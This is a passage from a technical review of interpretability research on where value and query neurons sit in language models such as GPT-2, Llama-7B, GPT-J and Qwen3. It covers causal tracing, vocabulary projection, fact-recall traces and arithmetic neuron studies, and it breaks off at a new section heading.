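For Llama-7B, the layers identified also depend on which token positions the search includes. In the 2025 work on gender bias, the query neurons that responded to words such as "nurse" were close to the range in the table, but the general neurons at the start token were in layers 1 and 2. Yu and Ananiadou found only about 3% of the attention value neurons at the start token's position, but the inner products there were so large that the general neurons still ranked near the top. Leaving out the start token would therefore make Llama-7B's query neurons look deeper.

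### The earlier map of a 16-layer model

The 2023 preprint reports a similar analysis of a smaller model, with layers 0 to 15, but for only one prompt. Yu and colleagues took the 100 feed-forward neurons with the largest direct contributions to "Paris" and the 100 with the highest query scores, then counted both groups by layer. The value neurons were mainly in layers 11 to 13 and the query neurons mainly in layers 0 to 3. Tracing the query scores back directly or iteratively gave similar results.

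Attention layers 12 to 15 raised the logit of "Paris" above that of "London", and feed-forward layers 11 to 13 contributed most to raising it above that of "Bordeaux". According to Yu, attention layers 9 to 11 provided most of the activation for the feed-forward neurons that favoured cities. In GPT-2 large and Llama-7B too, medium-deep attention layers activate feed-forward value neurons in later layers.

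When Yu and colleagues added up each layer's effects on all later feed-forward neurons, weighting each neuron by its contribution to "Paris", feed-forward layers 1 to 3 had the largest net benefit. But their inner products were negative both for the neurons that helped "Paris" and for those that hurt it. These layers lowered the coefficients of both groups, and helped because they weakened the harmful group more. If a layer reduces the help by 2 and the harm by 5, the answer still gains 3. Single neurons in layers 1 to 3 may well have activated value neurons, but the layers as a whole worked mainly by lowering coefficients.

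In the same preprint, the log probability of the next token, averaged over 1,000 random sentences, rose at every layer and rose faster in the lower layers than in the upper layers. By this measure, the lower layers contribute more, which seems to contradict the idea that the answer comes from deep layers.

The starting vector probably explains much of this. Yu and colleagues project vectors with the same matrix the model uses to embed input tokens, so the vector for "is" should initially favour "is" itself. Any layer that removes this preference raises the log probability of nearly every other token, not only the correct one. Random sentences also contain many easy predictions, such as the end of a common phrase, that don't require the model to recall a fact. The finding that value layers are deep comes from questions about facts, so it may not hold for every next token.

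The lower layers also had more neurons that contributed, both for and against the next token. A large total in a lower layer can therefore come from many contributions that are each too small to put a neuron in the top 100.

### How often the two roles coincide

Yu and colleagues measured the overlap between value neurons and query neurons on the Paris prompt. In each feed-forward layer, they took the ten neurons that helped "Paris" most and the ten that hurt it most. They then counted how many of these 20 were also among the 20 strongest queries for at least one later feed-forward layer.

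| Feed-forward layer | Share that also ranked as strong queries |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 60% to 85% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 13 | 40% |
| 14 | 25% |

In most layers, the neurons with the largest direct effects also sent strong signals to later layers, even those that directly lowered the probability of "Paris". This is a reason not to treat value neurons and query neurons as separate populations in different parts of the model.

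The early layers also tended to act on the same few later neurons. For every pair of feed-forward layers, Yu and colleagues listed the five neurons in the later layer that the earlier one contributed to most. Layer 13 has 13 feed-forward layers below it, so its lists have 65 places. Only about 14 different neurons, 21% of 65, filled them. Many of the neurons that recurred in the upper layers also had some of the largest direct effects on "Paris".

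This could mean that the early layers jointly activate the important neurons. It could also reflect the length of the subkeys, because a neuron with an unusually long subkey has large inner products with almost any vector. Dividing each inner product by the length of the subkey would help distinguish these explanations.

### Attention heads

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) found that related kinds of fact, such as languages, capitals and countries, share many of the attention heads most important for writing the answer.

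They tested this by ablating the top 1% of heads for one kind of fact, which is about seven of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large and ten of the 1,024 in Llama-7B. This harmed predictions for related kinds of fact far more than predictions for unrelated kinds. The result is better evidence of specialisation than the comparison with random neurons, because it shows that the model can still make other predictions without those heads.

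The test doesn't show that the heads store individual facts. Questions about languages and capitals usually mention a country, so one head could help answer both by reading several of the country's properties from the vector at its name. The two kinds of question would then share heads even if most of the knowledge were in the feed-forward layers that built this vector.

In the 2025 paper, the layers that a search found depended on the score used. Yu and Ananiadou used 2,000 sentences about gender stereotypes to rank the heads of Llama-7B twice, first by log probability increase and then by how much ablating each head reduced the measured bias. The top 20 heads by log probability increase were mostly in layers 15 to 31, while the top 20 by ablation were spread over all layers.

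Four heads were in both lists. Two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, so the rankings are related, but most heads in each list were not in the other. Head 25 in layer 29 had the highest log probability increase, while ablating head 7 in layer 18 had the largest effect. Yu and Ananiadou call the layer 18 head a "pivot" and suggest that its output already carries the gender bias and that later heads strengthen this bias.

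Under that interpretation, the layer 18 head both writes the answer and acts as a query for later components. The early-layer heads found only by ablation may also act as queries, but ablation alone can't confirm this.

### How much of the pattern the method builds in

Part of the separation between query and value layers follows from the definitions, since a query neuron must come before the value neuron it activates. If we picked two layers of a deep network at random and called the earlier one the query layer, the query layer would on average be a third of the way through the network and the value layer two-thirds. We should therefore expect query neurons to appear in earlier layers than value neurons even if the scores contained no information about the model.

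The order of the layers can't explain why query neurons are in different parts of the available range in the two models. An attention value neuron in layer 26 of GPT-2 large can receive signals from feed-forward layers 0 to 25, and the high-ranking query layers, 0 to 3, are at the start of that range. An attention value neuron in layer 23 of Llama-7B can receive signals from feed-forward layers 0 to 22, and most of the query layers that Yu and Ananiadou found are in the upper half of that range.

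Summing contributions to get the score also favours early neurons. A feed-forward neuron in layer 2 can feed nearly all the attention value neurons, but one in layer 25 can feed only those in layer 26 and above. If their connections were equally strong, the layer 2 neuron would score higher. This bias makes the result for Llama-7B more convincing, because its query neurons still rank highest in the middle layers. It also makes the early query layers of GPT-2 large less surprising. It should also contribute to the decline from 60% depth in neurons that are only query neurons, because fewer value neurons remain for them to activate.

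In the 16-layer model, the falling overlap at the top has a similar explanation. A neuron in layer 14 can qualify as a strong query for only one later layer, a neuron in layer 13 for two, and a neuron in layer 12 for three. If a neuron had an independent 25% chance of qualifying for each later layer, the expected shares for layers 14, 13 and 12 would be 25%, 44% and 58%. The measured shares were 25%, 40% and 50%. The chances are probably not independent, but the overlap could still drop without upper-layer neurons being poorer queries.

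The choice of score matters more for value neurons, because probability increase selects later layers in Llama-7B than log probability increase does. Scores that rely on the unembedding matrix may also leave out early neurons whose outputs promote the answer only after later layers transform them. These neurons have no direct effect, so by definition they are not value neurons. The claim that value neurons are in deep layers is therefore partly about where the model begins to represent its prediction in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

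A useful control for the query scores would be to recompute them with the value neurons replaced by randomly chosen attention neurons from the same layers. If layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2 large ranked just as high, their high rank would reflect how strongly they write to the residual stream in general. If they ranked lower, there would be better evidence that they supply information for the answer.

### Causal tracing and factual recall

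Studies that use neither of the two scores have broadly similar results. The best known, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), introduced causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on about 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the original vector at the last token of the subject, such as "France", recovered the most probability around layer 15. At that position, restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers had an average effect of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

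This fits the route from feed-forward query neurons at "France" to attention value neurons at "is". The depth fits less well, because layer 15 is about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, while the smaller GPT-2 large has high-ranking query layers at 0 to 3.

The two methods measure different things, so both results could be right. A vector restored at layer 15 includes what all the layers below it added, whereas a query score is assigned to the layer that added each part. Information that layer 2 added could therefore contribute to a peak at layer 15. When Meng and colleagues compared attention with feed-forward layers, they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single one had too small an effect. Their results can therefore identify a region of the model but not a particular layer.

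*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, followed the information between positions. They blocked the last position from attending to selected earlier tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. From this and related tests, they describe recall in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
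2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "capital of", to the last position of the prompt.
3. Later attention layers extract the answer from the subject's vector and write it at the last position.

In this account, the neurons that act in the first step resemble query neurons, and the attention neurons in the third step resemble value neurons. Yu and Ananiadou note that their gender prompts go through the same steps, with a word such as "nurse" in place of the subject. But neither causal tracing nor blocking attention shows that the early neurons work by matching the subkeys of particular later neurons. The early neurons could also change where the later heads attend.

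Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied the last part of the process in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. On prompts that asked for capitals, they projected the residual stream at the last position into the vocabulary after each layer. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the top token often changed from the country, such as "Poland", to its capital, "Warsaw", in the later layers. A feed-forward layer around layer 19 caused much of this change. Adding its output to the residual stream on other prompts also changed the top token from other countries to their capitals.

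This supports the idea that feed-forward layers play a value role deep in the network, but the vector isn't specific to Warsaw. It can work for many countries if it favours capitals in general and the residual stream already favours the right one. Yu and colleagues similarly concluded that in the 16-layer model, the feed-forward layers contributed the information that "Paris" is a city or capital, and attention contributed its connection with France.

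### What the weights alone show

Weights provide another kind of evidence, one that doesn't depend on a prompt, a target token or a list of value neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) projects the output weights of feed-forward neurons into the vocabulary and examines the distribution of the resulting scores. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set.

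Prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point of the model, and suppression neurons became much more common near the very end. The same pattern appeared in five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random initial weights, and in Pythia models of several sizes.

Prediction neurons are natural candidates for value neurons, so this agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's finding that value neurons are in deep layers. It may also explain why the feed-forward value neurons in the 16-layer model were mainly in layers 11 to 13 rather than the last two. However, the method relies on the unembedding matrix, as the log probability increase does.

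*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares each neuron's input weights with its output weights, without using the unembedding matrix, in 12 models with gated feed-forward layers. If the two point in similar directions, the neuron responds to a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron removes some of what it detects, which they call depletion.

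Enrichment neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, while depletion neurons were more common in later layers. Gerstner and Schütze link enrichment to the first step of factual recall, in which the model adds information about the subject. An enrichment neuron could well be a query neuron, because strengthening a direction makes later neurons with matching subkeys fire more. But this comparison involves only one neuron at a time, so it can't show whether any later neuron has such a subkey.

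Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) combined several such findings in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, without any further training. The models kept between 72% and 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although removing the first layer did much more damage. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference:

- detokenization, in which the model combines word pieces and nearby tokens into larger units
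- feature engineering, in which it builds up information about those units
- prediction ensembling, in which many neurons begin to favour possible next tokens
- residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove unlikely tokens and adjust the model's confidence

Most query neurons would belong to the first two stages and most value neurons to the last two. The stages are a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are gradual. If a model still works after two neighbouring layers are swapped, the difference between attention layers 26 and 27 probably matters little. Comparing the first and last thirds of a model is much safer than ranking adjacent layers.

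### GPT-J and Qwen3-8B

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, applied the same two scores to GPT-J and to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They wanted to edit facts that a model uses to answer multi-step questions, such as "The country that Mark Trumbo's sport originates from is", where the model has to identify the sport before the country.

In GPT-J, the number of feed-forward value neurons peaked in the middle and deeper layers and dropped sharply in the deepest ones. Query activity peaked one or two layers before the value neurons became active. Yang and colleagues ablated the top 100 query neurons in layers 16 and 18. Accuracy fell by 46.2% and 61.9%, respectively, and the number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. The other layers lost only 12 value neurons in total.

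This evidence is useful because it includes the effect on the value neurons as well as on the answer. It also suggests that query neurons can be much closer to their value neurons than one would expect from a map that puts queries in early layers and values in late ones. A control that removed 100 equally active neurons with low query scores would strengthen the evidence.

In Qwen3-8B, the query layers were in the middle to deeper part of the network, next to the value layers and sometimes overlapping them. Their positions also shifted with the subject of the question. This looks more like Llama-7B than GPT-2 large, but Yang and colleagues traced the queries of feed-forward value neurons, whereas the range of layers 12 to 25 in Llama-7B comes from the queries of attention value neurons. Their formula also uses a single subkey, even though Qwen3, like Llama, has gated neurons.

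The exact layers are hard to rely on, because different parts of the paper give different numbers.

| Part of the paper | GPT-J query layers | GPT-J value layers | Qwen3-8B query layers | Qwen3-8B value layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of activation patterns | 16 to 18 | 28 to 30 | 27 to 29 | 30 to 32 |
| Settings for the editing experiments | 3 to 8 | 26 to 28 | 25 to 27 | 28 to 32 |

The figures for Qwen3-8B roughly agree, but those for GPT-J don't. GPT-J has only 28 layers, so it has no layer 29 or 30, whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1.

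In a table ranking GPT-J's layers by value score, attention layers 5, 7 and 8 are among the top nine for all eight kinds of fact, alongside deep layers such as 26 and 27. If the ranking is right, GPT-J doesn't follow the rule that the most important value layers are all deep. But for languages and sports teams, the table gives the same layers in the same order for feed-forward and attention, which suggests a mistake.

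Yang and colleagues also used the map to choose which layers to edit. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell by 16.5% in GPT-J and 22.3% in Qwen3-8B when they left the three highest-ranking query layers unedited, and by 26.9% and 40.5% when they left the two highest-ranking value layers unedited. This doesn't confirm that the facts were in those layers, because Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed far from where tracing locates a fact.

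### Other recent models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a map of which layers hold value neurons and query neurons in Llama 3 or any Gemma model. Some recent work reports the layers of other kinds of important neurons, but doesn't separate those that write the answer from those that activate other neurons.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) examines seven legal tasks. In Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B, the most important neurons tended to be around the middle feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they were in the query and key matrices of attention, from shallow layers to deep ones. Neither of Yu and Ananiadou's scores covers those matrices, which determine where a head attends. If attention patterns matter as much as this result suggests in these two models, a map of value and query neurons would omit much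 of what determines the models' answers.

*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) looks for context-aware neurons in models that read retrieved documents before they answer. In Mistral-7B, these neurons were concentrated around layers 15 to 18 and 29 to 31. In Qwen2.5-14B, they were mostly in the upper layers, and in Llama-2-13B, they were spread over a wider range. Context-aware neurons are defined differently from value and query neurons, so these results are only indirect evidence about where value and query neurons are, but they show how much the location of one kind of neuron can vary between models of similar design.

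The layers where important neurons are found may depend on the prompts as much as on the model. The legal study notes that earlier work found important neurons in the middle feed-forward layers using short texts about fairly general knowledge, and suggests that this choice of text could explain why its own results differ. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) likewise located neurons using short questions with one-word answers such as "Paris" or "seven". To answer a question about a long contract, a model first has to find the relevant passage, so attention could play a larger role and the important neurons could be in other layers.

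## Following one prediction from neuron to neuron

On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou combine the two scores to follow a single prediction through a model, which completes the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They don't name the model. If it is one of the two in their paper, it must be Llama-7B, because the trace includes neuron 112 of an attention head, and heads in GPT-2 large have only 64 neurons.

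### From "Tim Duncan" to "basketball"

The tokenizer splits the player's name into "Tim", "Dun" and "can". The trace picks out one neuron from each of three stages:

| Neuron | Role | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron 5005, layer 5 | Query neuron, fires at "can" | basketball, Basketball, NBA, Jazz, asketball, jazz, Bird, basket, court, courts |
| Attention neuron 112, head 15, layer 15 | Value neuron and query neuron, writes at "of" | basketball, Basketball, asketball, NBA, basket, 球, Mount, hos, wings, ugby |
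| Feed-forward neuron 1674, layer 22 | Value neuron, fires at "of" | Jazz, jazz, basketball, rock, Basketball, Rock, hockey, Hockey, Pop, rugby |

Neuron 5005 adds its subvalue to the residual stream at "can". It and many other query neurons help activate attention neuron 112, which carries the information to "of", the last position of the prompt. The vector that neuron 112 writes there directly raises the probability of "basketball" and helps activate neuron 1674, which raises that probability further.

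Yu and Ananiadou say they did not verify how the information reached neuron 5005. The neuron receives only the vector at "can", and "can" on its own has nothing to do with basketball. They think it very likely that earlier attention layers had already copied information from "Tim" and "Dun" to that position. To check, one could block attention from "can" to those two tokens in layers 0 to 5, or replace "Tim" with "Isadora", since Isadora Duncan was a dancer, and see whether the neuron still fires.

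The evidence for the other two links is limited. The trace includes no query scores for these pairs of neurons and no results from switching off any of the three. The ablations of 1,000 query neurons and 300 value neurons show that such groups matter, but the model might still make this prediction without neuron 5005. The three neurons are best read as examples of what each stage contains.

Neuron 1674 is associated with at least two topics, sport and popular music, so researchers would call it polysemantic. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. The evidence for the music topic includes "rock" and "Pop", which have no connection with basketball like that of "Jazz". "Jazz" alone would not prove that the neuron is polysemantic, because the Utah Jazz are a basketball team. That may be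 why the word also appears in the list for neuron 5005, next to "Bird", the name of another famous player.

On this prompt, neuron 1674 probably does little harm by promoting music words. "Jazz" is an unlikely word after "plays the sport of", so raising its logit takes little probability away from "basketball". Raising the logits of "hockey" and "rugby" takes away more, because they are much more likely to come next. On a prompt about a saxophonist, the same neuron could be a value neuron for "jazz". Switching it off to remove a fact about Tim Duncan might therefore damage the model's predictions about music.

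### Reading weights through the vocabulary

The token lists come from vocabulary projection. This is a natural way to read a value neuron's weights, because the model also multiplies the neuron's output by the unembedding matrix. We should expect a value neuron for "basketball" to have "basketball" near the top of its list, since the score selects neurons that raise that token. The rest of the list is more informative. For example, attention neuron 112 also favours "NBA" and 球, the Chinese character for "ball", which the score for "basketball" didn't require.

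The subkeys that a query neuron matches can point in directions that produce only small logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so the neuron's projection onto the vocabulary may look like a random list of words.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended projection from subvalues to all the weights of a transformer. Projecting a subkey gives the tokens whose vectors have the largest inner products with it, which suggests what the neuron detects. For an attention head, they projected both sides of the combined value and output matrix to get a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry for "France" and "Paris", for example, estimates how much attending to the embedding of "France" would raise the logit of "Paris".

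They examined a few of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium by hand and found some whose largest entries linked words by gender, geography or spelling. In about 5% of feed-forward neurons, the top 100 tokens for the subkey and the subvalue overlapped by at least 15%. These neurons often dealt with a recognisable topic, such as months or organs of the body. In the other 95%, either the neuron seems to detect and write mostly different vocabulary, or at least one of the two can't be interpreted through tokens.

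To check the method on real text, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews. They compared the top tokens of the most active weights in a layer with those of the residual stream at the layer's output. These overlapped more than when the residual vector was drawn at random from elsewhere, so the projections capture something about what the model is computing. But the derivation leaves out normalisation and biases, and most of the evidence comes from GPT-2. Dar and colleagues also caution that the weights might be doing other things besides what a vocabulary reading shows.

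### Hidden-interpretable neurons

Some query neurons become readable if one first applies the transformation that an attention layer would apply to their output. Yu and Ananiadou call these neurons hidden-interpretable, and say that most query neurons are of this kind. They introduced the term in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. If $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $v$ is the neuron's subvalue, the two projections are

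$$U v \qquad \text{and} \qquad U\, W_O W_V\, v$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices of a later attention head. The attention weight would scale the second result but would not change the order of the tokens.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and the unembedding matrix reads the logits of "three", "rd" and "blue" from the first, second and third. A feed-forward neuron with the subvalue (0, 2, 1) then appears to promote "rd" most. Suppose also that an attention head has a single neuron, with the subkey (0, 1, 0) and the subvalue (1, 0, 0). The inner product of this subkey with the feed-forward neuron's subvalue is 2, so the head writes (2, 0, 0). Through this head, the feed-forward neuron promotes "three".

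Something similar happens in Llama-7B. The table shows some of the top tokens before and after applying the matrices of attention layer 15.

| Vector | Projected directly | Projected after attention layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "3" | rd, rum, quarters, Af | three, Three, RGB, triple, 3, triangle |
| Feed-forward neuron 4072, layer 12 | rd, quarters, PO, Constraint | III, three, Three, 3, triple |

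Some of the tokens in the direct projections are plausible continuations of the number. "Rd" turns "3" into "3rd", and "quarters" often follows "three". At the position of "3", the model has to predict the next token, and these vectors may partly help with that. The attention layer picks out the number itself, which the model needs at the last position to do the addition.

To test whether such neurons matter, Yu and Ananiadou searched the 176,128 feed-forward neurons in layers 0 to 15 of Llama-7B. They transformed each subvalue with the matrices of attention layers 0 to 16 and counted words for numbers or operations among the top 50 tokens. Then they switched off every neuron whose count passed a threshold and measured accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction.

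| Threshold setting | Neurons switched off | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,980 | 98.7% |
| 1 | 10,426 | 68.4% |
| 2 | 1,953 | 53.9% |
| 3 | 510 | 43.4% |

Switching off 1,953 random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 2.6%. The search selected its neurons without running the model on any arithmetic problems, so this result is good evidence that the transformed projections are meaningful. It is less clear that the selected neurons are specific to arithmetic, because the random neurons weren't matched to them for activity and there was no test on other tasks.

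The search is also looser than the definition. The paper describes the threshold as a minimum count, but a minimum of 0 should include all 176,128 neurons, so the cut-off was probably "more than" the number shown. As described, the search also includes attention layers that come before some of the neurons and so cannot receive those neurons' output. Multiplying by the matrices of a whole layer counts all its heads equally, but in a real run some heads attend to a position much more than others.

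### Neurons that recur across sentences

If neuron 1674 responds to sport in general, it should also appear for other athletes. Yu and Ananiadou looked for such recurring neurons by grouping sentences with the same type of answer and counting the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of them.

| | Value neurons that recur | Query neurons that recur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 27.6% | 15.7% |
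| Llama-7B | 14.1% | 5.2% |

These figures can't be due to chance. A neuron picked at random from GPT-2 large has about a 0.1% chance of ranking in the top 300 on any one sentence, so it would almost never rank that high on half of the sentences.

Sentences of the same type have different answers, such as "French" and "Arabic". A value neuron that recurs across them probably favours languages in general, so something else must determine which language is right. Query neurons recur less, as we would expect if many of them respond to a particular name, as neuron 5005 seems to. Some query neurons that do recur may be general neurons that would rank highly for any question.

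The lower figures for Llama-7B could mean that its neurons are more specialised. But the two models were tested on different sentences, and Llama-7B's larger set may have been more varied.

### Why "Paris" and not "London" or "Bordeaux"

The 2023 preprint by Yu and colleagues shows how general and specific information can combine. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they compared the logit of "Paris" in their 16-layer model with the logits of "London", a capital in the wrong country, and "Bordeaux", a French city that isn't the capital.

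"Paris" and "London" had similar logits until the end of layer 12. The last attention layers then separated them, entirely through what the heads copied from the position of "France". "Bordeaux" was always behind "Paris", mainly because of feed-forward neurons, most of which had city names among their top tokens. Yu traces most of these neurons' activation to what earlier attention layers had copied from "capital". The word "capital" therefore activated neurons that favour prominent cities, and "France" separately determined which of those cities the model predicted.

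Yu and colleagues also removed each earlier layer's output from the vector at "France" to see how this changed what attention layer 15 copied. When the attention weights could change, almost every removal affected the gap between "Paris" and "London". When the weights were held at their original values, the embedding of "France" mattered far more than the output of any layer.

The value and output matrices of layer 15 can therefore extract "Paris" from the embedding of "France" with little contribution from the layers in between. In later terminology, the embedding is hidden-interpretable, like the embedding of "3" in Llama-7B. The effects that came through the attention weights are harder to interpret because these weights are sensitive to any large change in a vector. Some of those effects could therefore be due to disruption rather than a loss of information about France.

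This differs from the usual account of factual recall, in which early feed-forward layers first add facts about the subject. Yu and colleagues also argue that their model doesn't store "France, capital, Paris" as a unit. The direct link from "France" to "Paris" may be specific to this prompt. Such a link would be useful because the two words occur together so often in text. A model is less likely to have one between an obscure athlete and his sport.

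Some helpful neurons had no obvious meaning. One feed-forward neuron that helped separate "Paris" from "Bordeaux" had nineteenth-century years as its top tokens. Those tokens form a plausible topic, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from them that the neuron helps predict capital cities. Other neurons had city names at the very bottom of their token lists and lowered the probability of "Paris" when they fired.

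### "3+5=" with and without one head

The basketball trace starts from neurons with high scores. In their arithmetic study, Yu and Ananiadou instead start from a component whose removal noticeably worsens the model's performance, then look for the neurons that depend on it. Their method, comparative neuron analysis, calculates each neuron's log probability increase in two runs that differ in one respect and ranks the neurons by how much their scores change.

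To find the component, they switched off each of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit arithmetic problems. Switching off most heads hardly changed the overall accuracy of 74.8%. Only three heads lowered it by ten points or more when switched off, and each affected some operations more than others. Without head 22 in layer 17, accuracy on addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9%. Without head 19 in layer 14, accuracy on division fell from 51.4% to 13.8%.

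Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store parameters for remembering one-digit facts, such as 3 + 5 = 8. They found that removing the layer 17 head hurt additions with carrying about as much as additions without it. However, removing a head that only moved the digits to the last position would have the same effect, because every sum would fail without its inputs.

For "3+5=", the neurons whose scores changed most when they removed the layer 17 head were feed-forward neurons in later layers.

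| Neuron | Some of its top tokens | Score with the head | Score without it | Coefficient with the head | Coefficient without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, neuron 3696 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht | 0.82 | 0.13 | 6.21 | 0.95 |
| Layer 25, neuron 7164 | six, eight, Four, twelve | 0.31 | 0.07 | 8.44 | 2.08 |
| Layer 19, neuron 5769 | eight, VIII, 8, III, huit | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.79 | 1.28 |

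The head and the three neurons answer different questions about the prediction. Ablation finds the head, whose removal causes the failure but whose own contents are hard to read. The log probability increase finds the neurons that write "8", but many upstream components could have activated them. Comparing the two runs connects them, and Yu and Ananiadou use the result to divide the calculation into four stages:

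1. **Feature enhancing:** feed-forward neurons in shallow layers strengthen information about "3" and "5" at those positions. Many of them are hidden-interpretable.
2. **Feature transferring:** attention layers turn this information into a readable form and move it to the last position.
3. **Feature predicting:** the layer 17 head activates deep feed-forward neurons that favour "8".
4. **Prediction enhancing:** these neurons activate one another in order of depth, and each of them also raises the probability of "8".

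The neurons in the first stage are query neurons, and those in the last stage are both value neurons and query neurons. The layer 19 neuron's subvalue has large inner products with the subkeys of the layer 25 and layer 28 neurons. The layer 25 neuron's subvalue also has a large inner product with the layer 28 neuron's subkey.

The tests of the later stages go further than the ablations in the neuron attribution paper because they check whether a small group of neurons is sufficient as well as necessary. For each sum, Yu and Ananiadou switched off the 99 feed-forward neurons whose scores changed most. They then left those neurons on and switched off all the other deep feed-forward neurons. To test the fourth stage, they switched off a single neuron from the group's lowest layer and measured the coefficients of the important neurons. They repeated this for division and for GPT-J.

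| | Llama-7B, addition and subtraction | Llama-7B, division | GPT-J, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy without the 99 neurons | 100% | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Fall in accuracy when only the 99 remain in deep layers | 3.9% | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| Fall in coefficients without one low neuron | 15.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The first column is strong evidence. Layers 17 to 31 of Llama-7B contain 165,120 feed-forward neurons, and 99 of them did nearly everything these layers needed to do for a one-digit sum. The other columns give much weaker support. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that all four stages are present in every case, but for division and for GPT-J, many of the important neurons lie outside the group and the fourth stage is barely visible.

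They also used the comparison to study LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. They trained 32 versions of Llama-7B on two-digit arithmetic, each with LoRA in a different attention layer. Accuracy rose from 63% to around 90% when LoRA was in one of layers 1 to 9. In the layer 9 version, the coefficient on "3+5=" rose from 8.4 to 16.1 for the layer 25 neuron and from 3.8 to 9.2 for the layer 19 neuron, but fell from 6.2 to 3.6 for the layer 28 neuron.

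Fine-tuning hadn't changed the weights of these neurons, so the improvement must have come from the inputs they received. The model already had neurons that could write the answer, and training made the upstream signal activate most of them more strongly. Dar and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews. The changes to the subkeys projected to words such as "masterpiece", but the changes to the subvalues did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because classification doesn't require neurons to write words.

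### Arithmetic neurons since 2024

A model can hardly have a separate set of neurons for every possible answer, although "eight" neurons explain one-digit sums neatly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which proposes that models use a "bag of heuristics" in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron might promote results between 150 and 180, and another might promote results that end in 8. Under this proposal, the correct answer scores highest because it fits more of the active patterns than any other number.

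The layer 25 neuron in Llama-7B fits this account quite well. Its top tokens are words for the even numbers four, six, eight and twelve in several languages. It may promote even results in general, in which case it helps "8" on this sum and would help "6" on another. By the log probability rule, it does not help separate "8" from "6", so other neurons have to do that.

Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models, which represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. For each format, they ranked feed-forward neurons at the last position by how much the prediction changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a different sum. This measures the neuron's total effect, so it doesn't separate value neurons from query neurons. But in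 Llama-3-8B they looked only at the second half of the network, where many of the neurons they found probably write the answer.

The three formats shared a core of neurons, and the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When the researchers kept a few hundred shared neurons per layer and replaced the other late feed-forward neurons with their average activations, the model preserved nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random ones.

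Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons fire, and that the model doesn't use a different circuit for each format.

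The experiment doesn't explain why the neurons fired wrongly. In the successful run, they were already writing the correct answer, so copying their activations largely copies the answer. The fault could lie with the upstream neurons and heads that should have activated them, as other work reviewed by Naganna and colleagues suggests. One 2025 study found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last position for direct sums, but these connections failed on word problems and code. Another found that models first form an abstract representation of a word problem and then calculate. Different formats may therefore reach the same value neurons through different query neurons.

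Naganna and colleagues also labeled the shared neurons by the patterns they respond to. In Llama-3-8B, the labels for addition concerned the result far more often than the numbers being added, as one would expect of neurons close to the output. On average, two formats had 75% of a neuron's labels in common, and 31% of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats. That share was highest for addition, at 54%, and much lower for the other operations.

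## Finding the two roles with other methods and other units

Most other attribution methods estimate how much a prediction would change if a neuron stopped firing. They can therefore find neurons that a search for value neurons misses. Like ablation, though, they don't show on their own which role a neuron plays.

### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

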